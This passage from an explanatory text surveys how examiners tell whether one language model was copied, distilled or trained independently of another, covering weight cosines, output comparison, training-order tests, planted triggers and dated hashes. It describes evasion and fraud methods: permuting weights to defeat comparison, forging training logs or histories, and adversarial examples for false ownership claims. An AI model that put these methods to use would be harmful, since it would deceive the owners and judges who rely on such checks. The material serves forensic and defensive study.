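If the suspect model's weights are available, an examiner should first compare them with those of the owner's model, because the comparison takes little effort and needs none of the owner's records. Memorisation tests matter most when the suspect model can be queried only through an interface or the copier has disguised the weights.

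### Same data, same outputs or same weights

A suspect model may resemble the owner's because it was trained on the same data, was trained on the outputs of the owner's model, or was built from its weights. Owners need to distinguish these cases because a rival may have every right to train on public text. The next table shows which of the three can produce a positive result in each test.

| Test | Same data | Owner's outputs | Owner's weights |
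|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | No | No | Yes |
| Training-order test | No, if the order was private | Only with an enormous number of outputs | Yes |
| Planted triggers | No, if the triggers stayed private | Only if the outputs contained them | Yes, if they survive |
| Shared mistakes on unpublished data | Only after a leak, and with fewer identical mistakes | Yes, if the outputs covered that material | Yes |
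| Dataset inference | Yes | Yes in image classifiers, but more weakly | Yes |
| Output comparison | Often | Probably | Usually |

Dataset inference is unreliable when models share public training data, because it detects the effect of the data, which appears in any model trained on it. Output comparisons have a similar problem, since models trained on the same text learn to continue it in the same way.

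Models can also have similar internal activations even when none derives from another. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, put 200 questions to seven such models. On a scale where 1 means identical activations, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. An earlier method treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated, so it would not have identified any of these pairs as unrelated. When the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training had made the models more alike. They also found that a small Qwen3 model resembled an older Qwen2.5 model more closely than it resembled its own instruction-tuned version. Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 both come from Alibaba and may well share training data.

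Those scores include a correction that some methods leave out. Tang and colleagues got a similarity of 0.976 for two unrelated sets of random numbers without the correction and 0.001 with it. An expert witness who quotes a high activation similarity should be ready to say which formula produced it.

A private training order and the random starting values of the weights avoid the problem, because neither comes from the data. Comparing weights can also distinguish copying from distillation. In most current networks, each layer adds its result to its input, which gives all trained models a common pattern in their weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, subtract this pattern and compare what remains. In their tests on GPT-2 and a simpler kind of network, every descendant scored higher than every independent or distilled model, even when the descendant had been fine-tuned,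 had lost some of its weights or was stored at lower precision. They also correctly identified which three of ten public models were related to LLaMA 2.

If two models give similar answers but their weights don't match, the rival may have distilled the owner's model or trained on the same data. The owner could tell which by looking for something that was in the model's answers but in no dataset the rival could have collected, such as the model's own mistakes on unpublished material. Account records showing who requested the answers would also work.

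### Comparing weights

Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights at matching positions have almost nothing in common. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly. A simple measure of resemblance is the cosine, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report a cosine of 0.998 between Mistral 7B and a compressed copy of it, and 0.003 between that copy and an unrelated model of the same shape. Their tool combines the cosine with three other measures. It reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes.

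They tested it on 13 public models whose developers had documented the parent. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates all 13 times, and none of 107 unrelated pairs reached its threshold for reporting a match. These samples are small. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and it could be higher still because the same few models recur in many of the pairs. At the same confidence level, 13 correct results out of 13 mean the tool could still miss up to a fifth of derived models.

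The tool can also estimate the proportions in which models were merged, if the examiner names the candidate parents. The developer of Monarch-7B published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were too alike and the merging method had added noise. If the examiner leaves out a true parent, the estimated proportions will describe more distant ancestry.

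A copier who has the weights can disguise them by reordering the units within a layer and rearranging their connections to match. The model's answers stay the same, but the numbers no longer line up, so the cosine falls. Some properties of each weight matrix survive this, including its singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore treat a low cosine combined with matching singular values as a warning sign. The copier can also change the number of layers. The test returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

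Reordering a model doesn't hide memorised data, because the reordered model gives every text the same likelihood as before. The training-order test would therefore return the same result, apart from rounding errors.

### Comparing outputs

An examiner who has neither weights nor records can only test whether the suspect answers like the owner's model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the models the same random prompts and record how often the suspect's next token matches that of the owner's model, and how often it matches that of each of several control models that are not the suspect's ancestors. If the suspect matches the owner's model significantly more often than it matches any control, they classify it as derived from the owner's model.

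The table below shows the test's results on two collections of public models. Precision is the share of accusations that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models that the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, 1–4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

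This test's precision falls as the number of prompts rises. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it also makes the test sensitive to slight, real resemblances between models that have no common ancestor. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test, it classified two separately trained Pythia models as related.

The figures come from a search among many possible parents. When the examiner named one candidate in advance, precision was close to 100 per cent. Nikolić and colleagues also found that prompts on which the other models disagree are more informative. With 500 such prompts, they got accuracy similar to that from 3,000 random ones. They assume throughout that the copier is not trying to evade the test.

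### When agreement adds weight

Two positive results are much stronger evidence than one only if the two tests would wrongly flag an innocent model for different reasons. Suppose an output comparison and dataset inference each wrongly flag one innocent rival in 20. If their errors were independent, both would flag only one in 400. But both are likely to flag a rival that trained on the owner's public data, so the true figure could be close to one in 20. Similar activations would then add little evidence, because shared data explains those too.

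A training-order test adds more because the owner shuffled the data independently of what the rival read, so a p-value of 0.01 means the same whether or not the rival behaves like the owner's model. Combined with the output comparison, it reduces the chance that an innocent rival fails both tests to about one in 2,000. Matches in both the weights and the training order are even harder to explain away, because an innocent explanation for one, such as a mislabelled file, rarely accounts for the other. However, if both tests use the same mislabelled file, the error affects both results.

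Evidence from outside the model can matter as much as any test. *Stemma* warns against using its scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement, and recommends reading them alongside licences, development records and other technical evidence. The MiniCPM team's case against Llama3-V was persuasive partly because the two models had matching code as well as shared mistakes, and Llama3-V's weights ran on the MiniCPM team's own software.

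### How a positive result goes wrong

**Missing or unsuitable control models.** A similarity score means little without scores from unrelated models for comparison. When Nikolić and colleagues reduced their control set to four randomly chosen models, precision fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and below 10 per cent for the smaller, more varied ones, where more than nine accusations in ten were false. General-purpose controls are a poor check on a specialised suspect, because any two medical models will agree more with each other than with a general chatbot. The fault is easy to spot because the accuser gives either no scores for other models or scores only for models of a different kind from the suspect.

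A reference model that shares the owner's training order isn't independent, and it can hide a real copy by cancelling part of the evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues' tests seem to include an example. When the reference was a single Pythia model trained in a different order, the p-value for the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter model was 8 × 10⁻²⁰. It rose to 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is weaker evidence, when the reference was the average of 11 Pythia models. At least four of the 11 had been trained in the same order as the model under test, although the smaller models in the average may also have weakened the result. An examiner can check for this problem by repeating the test with reference models from two other developers. The evidence should point in the same direction each time, although its strength will vary.

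Running many tests without correction makes a false alarm more likely. An owner who tests 20 independent rivals at a threshold of 0.05 has a 64 per cent chance of at least one. The simplest correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of tests. Nikolić and colleagues use the slightly more lenient Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Trying five reference models on three parts of the training record counts as 15 tests, even against a single rival. If a report gives one result for one reference model and one part of the record without explaining the choice, readers should ask what else the owner tried.

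If a suspect model may have several parents, as a merged model does, the examiner also needs to control errors across all candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* describes a procedure that returns a set of models guaranteed, at a chosen confidence level, to contain every true relative.

An owner could forge a training log after the fact by sorting texts by the suspect model's likelihoods, which would produce a very strong correlation. The statistics would not reveal the fraud, though an implausibly high correlation might arouse suspicion, since genuine ones are usually below 0.1. The judge therefore needs proof of when the log was created.

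### Dated records and dishonest owners

A cryptographic hash provides that proof. The owner computes this short code from the record and publishes it somewhere that records the date and is outside the owner's control. The code doesn't reveal the record. In a dispute, the owner hands over the record and the judge recomputes the code. If the codes match, the record existed in this form when the code was published, because nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. If that was before the suspect model existed, the owner can't have fitted the record to the suspect.

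The date doesn't show that the record was honest when it was made. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, examined what a malicious accuser can do in advance. They assume a strict procedure in which the accuser must publish a dated hash of the evidence before the suspect model exists. The judge then checks the date and accepts the claim if the share of the accuser's examples that produce the claimed response in the suspect model exceeds a threshold.

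The attack uses adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gives the wrong label. Other models often mislabel these images too. The accuser makes images that are likely to get the same wrong label from any model trained for the task and registers them as a secret mark. When a competitor later releases an independently trained model, it gives the same wrong labels and so looks like a copy.

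Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes and found that all of them relied on evidence of this general form. They attacked five of the schemes, including dataset inference, and succeeded against every model they tried, among them Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar attacks on three other ways of comparing models. After these attacks, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

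A judge who sets the threshold just above the scores of known independent models will catch most copies but make false claims easier. Raising it to the lowest score of known copies makes false claims harder, but lets a copier escape by weakening the evidence slightly. Liu and colleagues consider the average of the two the most sensible threshold in practice. A judge can do better by running the accuser's actual examples on several independent models. If the examples were designed to incriminate a model that didn't yet exist, they will probably incriminate these models as well.

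A training record is open to the same kind of fraud. Before any dispute, a dishonest owner could list texts from the least to the most predictable, publish the list's hash, and claim to have trained in that order. Mostly the same texts are predictable to any later model, so even a model that wasn't copied would show a positive correlation between a text's position in the list and the probability the model assigns it. Subtracting a reference model's scores would remove only part of that correlation. The p-value is valid only if the order was random, so the owner has to prove that it was. One way is to publish the hash of an unshuffled list, then shuffle the list with a seed taken from a later public event, such as a lottery draw. Anyone with the list can repeat the shuffle.

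### What a negative result rules out

A negative result may mean that the models are unrelated, but it may also mean that the examiner tested too few texts, that the original was too small to memorise much, or that later training weakened the traces. The examiner can work out beforehand how likely the test is to detect a related model.

In a training-order test on n sequences, a copy with a true correlation of ρ gives an average t of about ρ√n. For an 80 per cent chance of a p-value below 0.01, the examiner needs roughly

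n = (2.33 + 0.84)² / ρ² ≈ 10 / ρ²

Here 2.33 is the value t must exceed for a p-value below 0.01, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for t to exceed that value four times in five. The table applies the formula to correlations calculated from Kuditipudi and colleagues' results.

| Copy | Correlation | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, unaltered | 0.080 | 1,600 |
| Pythia 1.4B, unaltered | 0.032 | 10,000 |
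| Pythia 6.9B after instruction tuning on Tülu | 0.034 | 8,700 |
| OLMo 7B after instruction and preference tuning | 0.010 | 100,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B (instruction-tuned) after further supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 | 400,000 |
| OLMo-1.7 7B after 2,300 billion more tokens | At least 0.0019 | Up to 2.9 million |

A test on 10,000 sequences would almost certainly detect the first copy but usually miss the last three. Reducing the model from 6.9 to 1.4 billion parameters raises the number of sequences the test needs about as much as the Tülu fine-tuning does.

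The owner can't know the correlation in the suspect, but can estimate it by making practice copies. The owner fine-tunes their model in several ways the copier might have used, including the heaviest training the copier could plausibly afford, and runs the test on each result. They then use the weakest correlation to calculate the sample size. The practice tests should use the reference model planned for the real test, since a worse reference model lowers the correlation.

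After a negative result, the examiner should report the largest correlation that the data still allow. Suppose 100,000 sequences give a correlation of 0.001, which is well within the range of chance. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is

0.001 + 1.645 / √100,000 ≈ 0.006

If lightly tuned practice copies have correlations around 0.03 and heavily retrained ones have correlations of 0.004, the suspect is very unlikely to be a lightly tuned copy, but the test cannot show whether it is a heavily retrained one.

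Similar calculations work for other tests. In dataset inference, if the difference between training and held-out texts in practice copies is a tenth of a standard deviation, the examiner needs about 2,000 of each for the same 80 per cent chance. If each planted trigger has a 10 per cent chance of surviving the copier's training, independently of the others, ten triggers give a 65 per cent chance that at least one still works, and 30 give 96 per cent. But one round of fine-tuning may remove all of them together, which is a reason to plant more than one kind of mark.

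### Two disputes without a settled answer

In July 2025, an anonymous group accused the Chinese company Huawei of deriving its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group measured the standard deviation of the attention weights in every layer of each model. Compared layer by layer, the two models' values had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party was able to repeat it.

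The score is high, but a correlation between two curves is much weaker evidence than a match between individual weights, because two models could have similar curves if their developers made similar design choices. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested the same kind of measure on pairs of independent models and on pairs of different sizes from one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two sets of scores overlapped substantially around 0.92. They rescaled the scores, so their 0.92 may not be equivalent to the group's 0.927, but the overlap suggests that a high correlation can arise from a similar training method. Across more than 110 pairs, the measure they propose instead, based on the overall size of the weights in each layer, more clearly separated independent models, models from one series and models with a common base.

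Only Alibaba could have run a training-order test, and only if it had kept its training log. A positive result would have been much harder to dispute than the curves, but without an estimate of how much retraining the test could withstand, a negative result would have been weak evidence against copying.

The second dispute concerns distillation. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026) reported the accusation against Kimi K3, a model from the same company whose earlier work Cursor had used without announcing it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers responded that there was no evidence for the distillation claims, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026)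 reported that in September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

Comparing weights could not settle either accusation. Similar answers from the models would not be enough, since Moonshot could have trained on much the same public text. The best evidence would be account records, which only the accusers and their customers hold. Outsiders can't assess the claims until someone discloses those records or lets a neutral party inspect them.

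### Checking by a third party

An owner that discloses only part of its training record has to disclose enough for the test to work. With a million sequences, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.003. The owner must also not choose the sequences after seeing the suspect's scores, because it could then pick texts that happened to fit. The judge can prevent this by drawing the sample at random.

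Checking a single hash of the whole record requires the whole record. A hash tree lets the owner prove that one batch was in the record without disclosing the others. The owner hashes each batch separately, hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats this until one code remains, then publishes that code. To prove later that a batch was in the record, the owner reveals the batch and the neighbouring code at each level, which takes 20 codes for a record of about a million batches. Adding a random number to each batch before hashing stops outsiders from testing guesses about its contents.

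The judge may also want to know whether the record describes the training that really took place. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use memorisation to check this. They had regulators and customers in mind, who might want proof that a developer had not trained on forbidden material. The developer gives a trusted examiner the data in order, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. For each example, the examiner calculates

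memorisation = average loss on held-out data − loss on the example

If the record is true, memorisation of each segment of data should be highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, and then decline. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and in Pythia models. It was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million, and it disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a false data order.

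The same measure gives an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the developer could have secretly left out. The examiner calculates how much memorisation of each example rose between one checkpoint and the next, and finds the level below which a tenth of the held-out examples fall. Examples the model trained on should rarely fall that low, but about a tenth of any missing examples should, because they would behave like held-out ones. If 3 per cent of the claimed examples fall below the level, at most about 30 per cent can be missing. The limit is cautious, since some genuine training examples also fall below the level. The examiner needs only a small sample of the data, and can retrain a few suspicious segments to see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next. Choi and colleagues put the extra computation at as little as 1.3 per cent of that used in the original training.

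These checks can help both sides in a provenance dispute. An owner can show that its log matches its checkpoints, which a dated hash alone can't do. An accused developer can produce a record of training its model from random weights, which no negative test result could provide.

A copier might respond by faking such a history. The crudest method is to choose starting weights that look random but are already close to the stolen model's. Another is to design or reorder batches so that they push the weights towards the stolen model's. Choi and colleagues would therefore require developers to fix the starting weights and the data order in advance, using a random seed that the examiner can verify. This helps only developers who prepared before training began. The examiner also has to see the data and the weights, and Choi and colleagues leave how to keep them confidential to later work. They claim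 only that the checks catch the attacks published so far, not every possible forgery.
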